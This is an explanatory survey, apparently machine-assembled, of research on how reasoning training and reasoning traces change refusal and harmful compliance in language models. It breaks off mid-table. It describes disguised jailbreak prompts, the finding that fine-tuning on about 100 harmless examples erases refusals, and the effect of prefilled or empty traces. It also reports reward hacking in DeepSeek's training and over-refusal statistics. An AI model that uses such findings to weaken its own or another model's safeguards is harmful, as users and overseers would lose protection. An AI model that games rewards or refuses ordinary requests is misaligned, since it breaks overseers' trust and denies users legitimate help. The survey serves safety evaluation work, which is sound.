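# How Reasoning Changes Refusal and Harmful Output in Text-Only Language Models

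## How reasoning models answer, and how refusal is measured

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies train these models to act as assistants, which includes teaching them to refuse some requests, such as for help with a burglary. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, called the reasoning trace, before its answer. Most research on the safety of reasoning models goes back to o1, which OpenAI released in preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Both companies wanted better results in mathematics, science and code, but a reasoning model also writes a trace when somebody asks for something harmful, and the trace can change whether it refuses.

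### One request, two kinds of model

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, give the example of a user who asks Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, how to break into someone's house. The reply begins with "I cannot fulfill your request" and is 325 tokens long. With a chat model of this kind, there is only a prompt and an answer, and the first token the model writes is the first token the user reads. Whatever determines whether the model refuses therefore has to happen where the prompt ends and the answer begins.

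Given the same request, a reasoning model first writes its trace between a pair of special tags, then writes the final answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out that there are three points where the model could decide whether to refuse. The first is the step from prompt to trace, before any reasoning exists. The second is anywhere inside the trace, for instance after several paragraphs about who might want to know how locks fail. The third is the step from trace to answer, where the model could still refuse even if it never considered refusing in the trace.

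Outsiders cannot always read the trace. OpenAI said in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it would hide o1's raw reasoning and show users a model-written summary. DeepSeek-R1 displays its full trace, which is one reason so many experiments use it and its relatives. Here, "refusal" means refusal in the final answer unless a study measures it differently. A trace can contain harmful material even when the model refuses in its final answer.

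### Shallow refusal in chat models

Qi and colleagues call the safety training of chat models shallow because it mostly changes the first few tokens of the answer. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base version of the same model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started its answers with a refusal phrase, that figure fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had already learned from ordinary writing that a text beginning with a refusal seldom goes on to help.

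Safety training can therefore take a shortcut, making refusal phrases likely and leaving everything after them unchanged. To test whether this had happened in chat models, Qi and colleagues compared trained and base models token by token along harmful answers, using KL divergence, which measures how far two models' next-token predictions differ. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller later. They attribute this to how training works. People who write example refusals do not write ones that start to help and then stop, and a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening for the training to penalise. As a result, once an answer gets past its first words without refusing, the training does little to stop it from continuing.

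This comes from common training recipes, and other recipes can change it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, at token positions 20 to 100, presenting the training examples in a staged order suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard procedure did, averaged over three models.

A reasoning model generates its reasoning trace before its answer. A tendency to refuse at the start of the answer therefore takes effect only after the model has generated hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning.

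### How a model learns to reason, and to refuse

Developers turn a base model into an assistant with two main techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those with higher rewards. Safety training uses these techniques to teach the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Reasoning training applies them to problems such as mathematics and code.

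OpenAI disclosed little about o1 beyond the fact that reinforcement learning had shaped its chain of thought. DeepSeek published much more. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company first describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts. Simple rules then gave each attempt a reward r for a correct final answer and for placing the reasoning between the right tags, and the training compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

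advantage of attempt i = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training made attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The reward did not constrain what the reasoning contained, and because the problems came from mathematics, code and logic, this stage included no training on harmful requests. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

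R1 itself went through several more stages, and the last also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. For harmlessness, DeepSeek trained a separate reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and applied it to both the trace and the answer. The stage ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used general instructions and preference-based rewards only in the final 400.

R1 has 671 billion parameters, which makes it awkward to experiment on. DeepSeek also released smaller distilled models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It made them by fine-tuning open models from the Llama and Qwen families on about 800,000 samples, most of them generated by R1. The distilled models went through no reinforcement learning, and Yamaguchi and colleagues note that DeepSeek documents no safety training for them either. A large share of the published experiments use these models, so results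 about "reasoning models" often describe small models that were trained on a larger model's reasoning but did not go through its safety stage.

### Two rates

The harmful-compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts that a model complies with. Papers usually call it the attack success rate, even when the prompt is a plain request rather than an attack. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses. Suppose four invented models each receive 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

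| Model | Harmful-compliance rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| C | 12% | 4% |
| D | 5% | 30% |

Model A refuses every request, so it gets a perfect score in the first column but is useless. Model B gets a perfect score in the second column by complying with everything. In practice, the comparison that comes up is between models like C and D. If researchers trained C into D and reported only the first column, they could claim to have more than halved harmful compliance without showing that the new model refuses almost a third of ordinary requests.

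Real models have come close to these extremes. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that Meta's Llama 2 chat model with 70 billion parameters, run with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of a set of safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. A 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral fully refused 0.8% of the safe prompts, but complied with even the most unsafe prompts in the test.

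Both rates can improve at once. OpenAI found that o1-preview answered 93.4% of difficult harmful prompts safely, compared with 71.4% for its chat model GPT-4o, and complied with 97.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 92.4% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) reports both metrics, one for avoiding unsafe output and one for complying with benign requests.

### The test sets

Many of the harmful prompts used in this field come from StrongREJECT, a set of 313 that Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. The set covers six categories: illegal goods and services, non-violent crime, hate and harassment, disinformation, violence, and sexual content. The researchers kept only prompts that the leading models of the time refused and whose answers can be checked, because older sets were unreliable on both criteria. The widely used AdvBench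 is also repetitive, with 24 of its 520 prompts asking for bomb-making instructions.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes WildJailbreak, a training set of 262,000 prompt-response pairs that researchers also use for testing. The prompts are either direct or adversarial, meaning disguised in ways that real users have tried, and each kind includes both harmful and benign prompts. The benign prompts resemble harmful ones in form, so that a model trained on the set does not learn to refuse based on appearance alone.

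*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains 333,963 human annotations of about 100,000 distinct question-answer pairs, built on 16,851 prompts. An answer counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 harm categories.

XSTest measures over-refusal. It has 250 safe prompts that use the vocabulary of dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill a Python process", and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, many of which differ from a safe prompt by only a few words. Röttger and colleagues read the answers themselves and allowed for partial refusals, such as a reply that first objects to killing time at an airport and then suggests ways to do it. An automatic count with only the labels "refused" and "complied" has to give such replies one or the other.

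### How reliable the labels are

The cheapest way to label an answer is to search it for stock refusal phrases and count anything without one as compliance. This goes wrong when an answer contains neither a refusal nor any help. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes incoherent text, scattered with words from the request, that passes such a check as a success. Souly and colleagues compared automatic labels with human ratings of 1,361 responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found that phrase matching overstated harm by 0.48 on average. Their own method has a language model grade each answer:

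score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer that does not refuse but offers nothing specific or convincing. An answer rated 0.25 for specificity and 0.5 for convincingness scores 0.375, the average of the two. The rubric's scores were within about 0.01 of the human ratings on average.

Guard models, separate classifiers that label a prompt or response as safe, unsafe or a refusal, are the other common choice. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well such tools handle the long output of reasoning models. They put 60 StrongREJECT prompts to six reasoning models and labelled the 360 responses by hand. Llama-Guard, Meta's guard model, agreed with the human labels 88.2% of the time, compared with 80.9% for a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, 80.5% for OpenAI's moderation service and 70.2% for phrase matching. These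 figures cover only 272 responses, because Jiang and colleagues dropped every one that they could not confidently call safe or unsafe. All four scores are probably too high, since the dropped responses were the hardest to classify.

Human labelers also disagree. The crowdworkers behind BeaverTails agreed on safe or unsafe labels 81.68% of the time, which limits how well any automatic label can match human judgment. Reasoning traces may be harder to label than final answers. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), language-model judges gave the same rating as people on a five-point scale 86.7% of the time for final answers and 84.7% for reasoning traces. But the comparison used only 80 samples, so the two-point gap means little.

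Newer tools still have this problem. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) tested six evaluators on the same 400 human-labelled responses. The best, JADES, was right 92.3% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the StrongREJECT rubric and 88.3% for HarmBench's classifier. On a second set that left out plain refusals, one evaluator was 85.5% accurate, but more than a third of the responses it flagged as harmful were harmless according to the human labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that language-model judges did only slightly better than chance on 6,442 human-checked samples from adversarial tests. This is hard to reconcile with Mu's results, because those responses also came from adversarial prompts. The attacks may explain the difference, since some produce garbled text unlike anything the judges were trained to recognise. Subject matter also affects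 accuracy. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges are better at spotting violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

Two judges can agree on most responses but still disagree on many of those flagged as unsafe. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) had a second judge re-label 400 responses from one safety-trained model, and the two judges agreed on 361. But of the 62 responses that the first judge, Llama Guard, had called unsafe, the second judge called 26 safe. It also flagged 13 that Llama Guard had passed. The model's harmful-compliance rate is therefore 15.5% by Llama Guard and about 12% by the second judge. The effect is sometimes smaller. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), the rate ranged only from 1.96% to 2.82% across four judges. When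 two papers use different judges, a three-point gap between their rates is weak evidence of a real difference, but a thirty-point gap is much harder to attribute to labelling.

### One answer or five

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal on one occasion and compliance on the next. Jiang and colleagues therefore collected K = 5 responses to each prompt. With s = 1 for a safe response and s = 0 for an unsafe one, they defined:

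Safe@1 = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

Safe@K = 1 if every one of the K responses is safe, otherwise 0

If four of five responses to a prompt are safe, Safe@1 is 0.8 and Safe@K is 0. Averaged over 60 StrongREJECT prompts, the two measures differed considerably for the same models. These scores cover both the trace and the answer, so a response that refuses can still be rated unsafe if its trace is harmful.

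| Model | Safe@1 | Safe@K, K = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled into Qwen, 7B | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| R1 distilled into Llama, 8B | 47.7% | 18.3% |
| Kimi k1.5 | 72.7% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671B | 93.7% | 78.3% |

A single response from the full R1 is safe almost 94% of the time, but more than a fifth of the prompts led to at least one unsafe response in five tries. The table also shows that the 8B model reliably responds safely to some prompts and often fails on others. If it had the same 47.7% chance of responding safely to every prompt, all five responses would be safe for only about 2.5% of prompts, but the actual figure was 18.3%.

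Five samples per prompt is still a small number. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that a single sample misclassifies 7.6% of prompts and recommends using at least three. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) drew 10,000 samples for each of StrongREJECT's 313 prompts, without disguising the requests. Depending on the model, 6 to 60 times as many prompts produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples as in a single sample. In some cases, the models' safety ranking also changed.

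## What training a model to reason does to its refusals

Testing a model before and after reasoning training can show whether the training weakens refusal. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 1,000 BeaverTails prompts to Qwen-32B-instruct, Alibaba's chat model, and to three reasoning models of the same size. A moderation model released with BeaverTails classified the answers. The chat model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the prompts, compared with 60.4% for s1.1, 50.7% for R1 distilled into Qwen, and 29.5% for LIMO. The paper gives the rise for s1.1 as 43.7%, but it is 43.7 percentage points, which means s1.1 gave harmful answers 3.6 times as often as the chat model.

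Huang and colleagues treat Qwen-32B-instruct as the starting point of all three reasoning models, but this seems to be wrong for the distilled one. Jiang and colleagues list its starting point as Qwen2.5-32B, the base version from before chat training, so the 50.7% figure does not isolate the effect of reasoning training. The other two models, s1.1 and LIMO, did start from the chat model, and each was fine-tuned on at most about a thousand worked solutions. The rate rose by 43.7 points in s1.1 and by 12.8 points in LIMO, so the details of the training must matter a good deal.

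Huang and colleagues suggest that harm rises with reasoning ability. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, the chat model scored 40.4%, LIMO 49.5%, the distilled model 55.6% and s1.1 58.6%, and their harmfulness rose in the same order. But the pattern comes from only three reasoning models, one of which was trained from a different starting model.

Some of the answers counted in these percentages are not dangerous. For example, s1.1 reasoned for more than 700 words about what "the f word" is in Spanish and then named a swear word, and the moderation model flagged that answer.

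### The same test on a larger model

DeepSeek made its largest distilled model, R1-70B, by fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model that Meta had already trained to refuse. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the two, with GPT-4o as the judge. On AIR-Bench, a set of 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies, the share of safe responses fell from 52.9% for Llama to 46.0% for R1-70B. It also fell from 27.1% to 22.3% on 377 requests for help with cyberattacks, and from 70.4% to 43.2% on 500 tasks that involved running unsafe code.

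R1-70B was less safe than Llama on every test, by 5 to 27 points. Within AIR-Bench, it was more than 20 points less safe on security risks but 11 points safer on hate and toxicity. When harmful requests were disguised, R1-70B complied less often than Llama, at 74.6% against 82.1%.

Reasoning training made R1-70B worse at refusing harmful requests but no better at answering harmless ones. It fully complied with 94.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 96.8% for Llama, a difference of five prompts out of 250. When asked about Harry Potter's criminal history, for example, it replied that it had no access to internal company information.

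Jiang and colleagues also compared these two models. They used a safety classifier's flags to select 350 pairs of responses, one from each model, and asked GPT-4o which response in each pair was safer. GPT-4o chose Llama's in 45.7% of the pairs. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' results, but it does not show how often either model refuses. The pairs are not a random sample of the models' responses, and the safer response in a pair can still be harmful.

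### Twelve reasoning models compared

Before-and-after tests cover only a few models. Jiang and colleagues also surveyed twelve models, using 310 StrongREJECT prompts and 250 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak. The table gives the share of safe responses. Each model answered each prompt once, with no randomness in the choice of tokens.

| Reasoning model | Starting model | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak |
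|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled, 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.2% | 48.8% |
| R1 distilled, 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.4% | 49.6% |
| R1 distilled, 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 48.8% |
| R1 distilled, 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 42.8% | 54.8% |
| R1 distilled, 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 50.5% | 57.2% |
| R1 distilled, 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 55.3% | 67.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671B | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 84.7% | 62.8% |
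| Skywork-o1, 8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.1% | 53.6% |
| Sky-T1, 32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 51.4% | 50.4% |
| QwQ, 32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 97.1% | 64.0% |
| Gemini-Thinking | not disclosed | 89.5% | 53.2% |
| Kimi k1.5 | not disclosed | 76.4% | 46.4% |

The models' safety scores on StrongREJECT range from 19.2% to 97.1%, so reasoning models have no typical level of safety. The most informative comparison is between QwQ and Sky-T1, which both began as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and both learned to reason at length. QwQ responded safely to nearly every prompt and Sky-T1 to about half, and this difference comes from how their developers trained them. QwQ shows that a model can learn to reason at length and still refuse almost every plain harmful request in this test.

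The models' safety rates varied much less on the disguised requests. No model responded safely to more than 67.2% of them, and QwQ's rate fell to 64.0%. Models can be about equally unreliable on disguised requests even when their safety rates differ greatly on plain ones.

The scores for Gemini-Thinking and Kimi k1.5 need adjusting because both models run behind safety filters on their companies' servers, which may make them look safer than they are. As before, the scores also cover the reasoning trace.

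Jiang and colleagues conclude that safety improves with size within the R1 family. The distilled models mostly follow that pattern, although the 14B model scored below the 8B one on StrongREJECT. But the two largest models also differ from the rest in their training. R1-70B is the only distilled model that started from a chat-trained model, and the full R1 is the only one in the family with its own safety training stage.

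### Missing safety training

A model can comply with harmful requests because reasoning training damaged its refusals, or because it was never trained to refuse. Five of the six distilled R1 models started from base versions, so they had little safety training to lose. Their low safety scores are therefore weak evidence that reasoning training damages refusals.

As far as DeepSeek documents, the distilled models did not go through R1's safety stage either. They also learned from reasoning traces that R1 wrote before its own safety training. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company generated the reasoning examples in its 800,000-sample training set with a checkpoint that had completed only the first stage of reinforcement learning, and it added the rewards for harmlessness in a later stage.

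About 78% of those samples are problems in mathematics, code, science and logic. The rest cover general subjects such as creative writing, open-ended questions and role play. DeepSeek took part of this material from the data it had used to train its chat model V3. That data may include some refusals, but DeepSeek lists no separate category for them.

R1's safety training was short because longer training with preference-based rewards led to reward hacking, where a model finds ways to score well without behaving better. DeepSeek rates the trained model as moderately safe, about the same as the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. DeepSeek's chat service adds a filter that flags suspicious conversations by keyword and has DeepSeek's V3 model review them against written safety standards. The service can then withdraw the reply. A downloaded copy of R1 run without such a filter has only the model's own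 refusals as a safeguard.

Zhou and colleagues compared R1 with V3, the chat model that DeepSeek built from the same base. R1 responded safely to 51.6% of AIR-Bench prompts, against 38.8% for V3. It was less safe than V3 on cyberattack requests, at 7.4% against 14.6%, and far less safe on the code tasks, at 49.6% against 82.2%. R1 never went through V3's full chat training, so this does not compare the same model before and after reasoning training. The results suggest that R1's safety stage worked better for ordinary policy questions than for technical tasks. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model whose training is mostly secret, was safe on 70.1%, 80.9% and 95.4% of the same three tests.

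Newer open models also suggest that distillation itself is not the problem. Alibaba made Qwen3-8B much as DeepSeek made its distilled R1 models, by distilling a larger model without adding reinforcement learning. Alibaba's larger model, which has 235 billion parameters, had already completed all its training, including a general stage after the reasoning stage. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B refused more of their 1,946 prompts than the 7B and 8B distilled R1 models did. So did GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI explicitly trained to reason about safety rules. Some of the prompts were borderline rather than clearly harmful, so part of the difference could be over-refusal. Yamaguchi and colleagues also did not test these models before their reasoning training.

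### How harmless training can weaken refusal

The models s1.1, LIMO and R1-70B all started from chat models that already refused harmful requests, and they refused less after training on mostly harmless problems. A lack of safety training therefore cannot explain the drop in refusals. Researchers have proposed several other explanations.

The oldest explanation is forgetting. A neural network stores all its abilities in the same set of parameters, and each training step changes those parameters to reduce errors on the current examples. If the examples are all mathematics, a change that slightly weakens refusal does not increase those errors, so training does not correct it. If this explanation is right, refusal should weaken gradually, other unused abilities should weaken too, and the model should need substantial retraining to refuse again.

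Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, got a different result when they fine-tuned two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each on only 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The harmful-compliance rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen. Qwen's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%. Llama's fell substantially, from 68.6% to 55.0%, but this was much smaller than its loss of refusals.

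With 5,000 examples, harmful compliance rose no further, but Llama's MMLU score dropped to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Guo and colleagues conclude that refusal breaks early for some reason other than forgetting, which sets in with more data. The thousand or so examples used for s1.1 fall between those two points, while DeepSeek's 800,000 are far into the range where forgetting could matter.

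Guo and colleagues tested whether a few unusual examples cause most of the damage by pushing the parameters in a direction that conflicts with safety. Training Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least reduced the damage, but most of it remained. The model's harmful-compliance rate reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples.

#### Curvature

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from a puzzle. Earlier research suggests that refusal depends on a small number of directions in parameter space. A model has billions of parameters, so training on an unrelated subject should hardly move it along those directions. If 1,000 directions out of a billion mattered, about a millionth of a random change's squared length would lie along them.

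Their explanation begins with how much a change in the parameters damages refusal. For a small change Δθ, this is roughly:

damage ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's output responds to movement in each direction. F is close to zero in most directions, where movement is harmless, but large in a few, where even a small movement does a lot of damage. Springer and colleagues confirmed this concentration by estimating F from safe responses to BeaverTails prompts.

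Next comes the path that training takes. Let g be the slope of the training error at the start, and H its curvature, meaning how the slope changes as the parameters move. After a short training time t, the parameters have moved by:

θ(t) − θ(0) = −t g + ½ t² H g + smaller terms

Suppose g has almost no component along the sensitive directions, so the first term does little damage. H can still turn the path, and the second term can point towards those directions. Movement along them then grows with t², and because damage grows with the square of that movement, it grows with t⁴. In this early period, doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16, which would look like a sudden collapse after little initial damage.

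Springer and colleagues show mathematically that this follows if the curvature turns the path towards the sensitive directions, but not that mathematics problems or any other training data have this effect. They did not measure the turning, because that takes too much computing power for models of this size. Instead, they measured how far each model's total change overlapped with the sensitive directions. When they updated all the parameters, this score separated most of the harmful datasets from the harmless ones. It failed with LoRA, which saves resources by training only a small set of added parameters.

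In one experiment close to reasoning training, the researchers fine-tuned two small models on 100 grade-school mathematics problems. Another model then rated their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The average rating rose from 1.24 to 3.42 for Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 1.11 to 1.38 for Llama-3.2-3B. When Llama was fine-tuned with LoRA, its average was 1.10. The paper describes the loss of safety as inevitable under its conditions, so its explanation would have to be that Llama did not meet them here. That remains a guess without a measurement of the turning.

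#### Disrupted routing

Guo and colleagues propose that fine-tuning leaves a model able to recognise harm but breaks the step that turns recognition into refusal. They call this step routing and place it in the model's last layers.

To look for a refusal signal, they took the model's internal state after each layer, just before it wrote its first token, and converted that state into scores for possible next words. They then subtracted the highest score among words that signal compliance from the highest among words that signal refusal. In the original model, refusal words scored higher in the late layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the score for refusal words still rose from layer to layer, but the score for compliance words rose earlier and ended higher.

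They also copied internal states from the original model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the original lead for refusal words. A large effect is expected there, because the model computes its next word directly from that state, so replacing it almost replaces the answer. Copies from earlier layers had less effect, which is more informative.

The best evidence for the theory is how quickly refusal came back. Ten safety examples returned the harmful-compliance rate to 0% in a model fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, and 50 did the same after fine-tuning on 5,000. A model that had forgotten what is harmful should need more safety examples than that. Guo and colleagues also started the model's answers with a refusal phrase, which cut one version's rate from 85.7% to 34.9% without any training. They take this as a sign that the safety knowledge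 had survived, but it is weak evidence because Qi and colleagues had found that refusal phrases also reduce harmful compliance in a base model that never had safety training.

The curvature account of how training reaches the sensitive parameters is compatible with the routing account of what those parameters do. Guo and colleagues also estimated F, and found that after fine-tuning, the model's sensitivity in the final layer had grown 11.2 times for refusals but only 1.2 times for science questions.

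Neither study trained a model on long reasoning traces. Guo and colleagues used chat models. Qwen3-1.7B comes from a family that can reason before answering, but its training here used short solutions to school problems. The routing measurements do not carry over directly to reasoning models, because they concern the first token a model writes, and in a reasoning model that token begins the trace. A reasoning model could keep its routing intact and still comply if the reasoning in its trace leads it to.

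The two studies provide a comparison that the *Safety Tax* experiment lacks. Guo and colleagues raised harmful compliance by 56 to 69 points by training on 100 everyday instructions without reasoning, more than the 43.7-point rise for s1.1. The tests and models differ, so the sizes are only roughly comparable. Still, almost any further training might have weakened Qwen-32B-instruct's refusals, so the rise in s1.1 is not by itself evidence that reasoning makes a model less safe.

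### More damaging answers

Reasoning training can also change how much help a model gives once it complies. Zhou and colleagues measured this on AIR-Bench, using only prompts that drew unsafe answers from both models in a pair, so that differences in refusal could not affect the result. They scored the answers with two reward models from other researchers, trained to predict how helpful people would find a response. R1-70B's unsafe answers scored higher than Llama's, and R1's scored higher than V3's. Zhou and colleagues observed that the reasoning models usually gave more detailed and better structured answers. Reward models tend to give higher scores to such answers, so the results may partly reflect presentation, and they do not measure whether the instructions would work.

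A second test came closer to real harm. In 200 simulated conversations, each model tried to trick another language model, which played the victim, into giving up sensitive information or running malware. Refusals hardly affected the comparison, since Llama refused in 4% of conversations and R1-70B, V3 and R1 never did. Llama 3.3 then graded the attempts from 0 to 5 for persuasion, rapport and argument. R1-70B averaged 1.96 compared with 1.61 for Llama, and R1 averaged 2.89 compared with 2.17 for V3. The largest gap was in persuasion, where R1 scored 3.78 and V3 scored 2.58. Llama graded its own messages in some conversations, but that could not have affected the comparison between R1 and V3.

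DeepSeek also warns in *DeepSeek-R1* that better reasoning can make a harmful plan more practical to carry out. A harmful-compliance rate does not measure this, because a vague answer and a workable plan each count as one failure. If R1 and V3 complied with the same prompts, their rates would be identical, even though R1's answers would probably be more useful to an attacker.

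## The same model with reasoning switched off, cut short or extended

A reasoning model usually differs from a chat model in its training as well as in writing a reasoning trace, so researchers cannot isolate the trace's effect by comparing the two. They can do so by changing only how much a single model reasons before it answers.

The earliest experiments of this kind predate reasoning models. In 2022, language models solved arithmetic problems more reliably when the prompt told them to think step by step. Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!*, tried the same approach on harmful questions and tests of social stereotypes, and found that it made the models more likely to produce harmful or biased output. The problem was worse in larger models and milder in models that followed instructions better. But these models had not been trained to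 reason at length, so the result is a poor guide to models trained to do so through reinforcement learning or distillation.

### Three trace lengths in the distilled R1 models

Jiang and colleagues controlled the length of the trace in the six distilled R1 models. Whoever runs such a model can insert or remove tokens as it writes, including the tags that open and close its trace. The researchers compared the default with three settings:

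- **Empty trace.** They wrote the opening and closing tags themselves with nothing in between, so the model went straight to its answer.
- **One-sentence trace.** They wrote a single sentence of reasoning for the model, which remarked that it could answer "without thinking much".
- **Forced long trace.** Whenever the model tried to close its trace, they removed the closing tag, in some cases putting a word such as "Wait" in its place. They stopped after ten removals or 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

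By default, the 7B model responded safely to 36.4% of the 310 StrongREJECT prompts. With an empty trace it responded safely to 99.7%, which is all but one of them. The figure was 94.2% with a one-sentence trace and 42.2% with a forced long trace. The other five models followed the same pattern:

| Distilled R1 model | Default | Empty trace | One sentence | Forced long trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
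| 1.5B | 19.2% | 95.2% | 71.2% | 31.0% |
| 7B | 36.4% | 99.7% | 94.2% | 42.2% |
| 8B | 46.6% | 99.7% | 98.1% | 61.3% |
| 14B | 42.8% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 73.2% |
| 32B | 50.5% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 76.4% |
| 70B | 55.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.9% |

On 250 disguised requests from WildJailbreak, an empty reasoning trace still raised the share of safe responses to between 89.2% and 98.8%. A one-sentence trace was less reliable, and with it the 7B model responded safely to 64.0% of requests. Forcing a long trace raised the share of safe responses by only 1.6 to 12.4 points over the default.

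#### Why less reasoning helped

Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model without a trace cannot write unsafe reasoning that leads to an unsafe answer, so it relies on what they call its instinct for safety. This fits the shallow refusal that Qi and colleagues found in chat models. If a model is most likely to refuse at the start of its answer, an empty trace puts that point directly after the harmful request.

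The result is surprising because most of these models have no documented safety training. They must have learned some caution, perhaps from assistant-style text in the base models' training data or from refusals among DeepSeek's samples. Missing safety training cannot fully explain their low default scores, because these models could respond safely to nearly every plain request in the test but often failed to do so after reasoning.

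Part of the gain comes from the scoring, because an unsafe trace counts against a response and an empty trace cannot be unsafe. When Jiang and colleagues judged the two parts separately, 22.4% of the R1 models' StrongREJECT responses had an unsafe trace but a safe answer. Another 36.5% had an unsafe answer, far more than with an empty trace, so removing the reasoning must have made the answers safer too.

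Jiang and colleagues do not report how often the models refused harmless prompts in these settings. The high scores could therefore come from blanket refusals or vague answers, rather than from a better ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

#### Why more reasoning also helped

Jiang and colleagues were surprised that more reasoning did not make things worse, as it should if reasoning leads these models into harmful answers. They suggest that a longer trace lets the model revisit its reasoning and correct the parts heading towards an unsafe response. The results across model sizes are consistent with this explanation, because larger models are generally better at catching their own mistakes. On StrongREJECT, the forced long trace added 26 to 32 points for the three largest models but only 6 to 15 for the three smallest.

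However, the word "Wait" could have produced the improvement without the extra length, because a model that has just written it is likely to question what came before. The improvement was also unreliable in the 7B model. When Jiang and colleagues drew five responses to each of 60 prompts, forced reasoning raised the average share of safe responses from 35.3% to 45.0%, but the share of prompts for which all five responses were safe stayed at 15.0%.

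The models' natural response lengths are even harder to interpret. Unsafe responses tended to be longer than safe ones, but carrying out a request takes more words than declining it, so this correlation would appear even if the length of the reasoning had no effect on refusal.

### Both rates with reasoning on and off

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) later measured what Jiang and colleagues left out. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, they gave four other open reasoning models harmful and harmless prompts, with reasoning on and off. The models were Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo-3-7B-Think, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

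The researchers chose difficult prompts because the more cautious models already refuse most requests in the standard tests. Of the 2,500 harmful prompts, 2,000 were disguised requests from WildJailbreak. The other 500 came from FORTRESS, a set of expert-written prompts about weapons, terrorism, political violence and crime. The 2,885 harmless prompts came from three collections that test for mistaken refusals, for example with questions that only sound toxic.

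Each model answered every prompt 32 times with reasoning and 32 times without, or almost 345,000 answers per model. Four guard models judged whether each answer was a refusal. Ri and colleagues counted a prompt as refused if more than half of the 32 answers in a given mode were refusals. They labelled only the final answer, so unlike in the R1 experiment, an unsafe trace could not affect the result.

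#### How the models behave by default

The first two columns of figures show the models' results on the difficult prompts with reasoning on. The last two show their results on the more familiar StrongREJECT and XSTest.

| Model | Harmful compliance, difficult prompts | Over-refusal, difficult prompts | Harmful compliance, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% | 30.1% | 1.1% |
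| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% | 17.3% | 3.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
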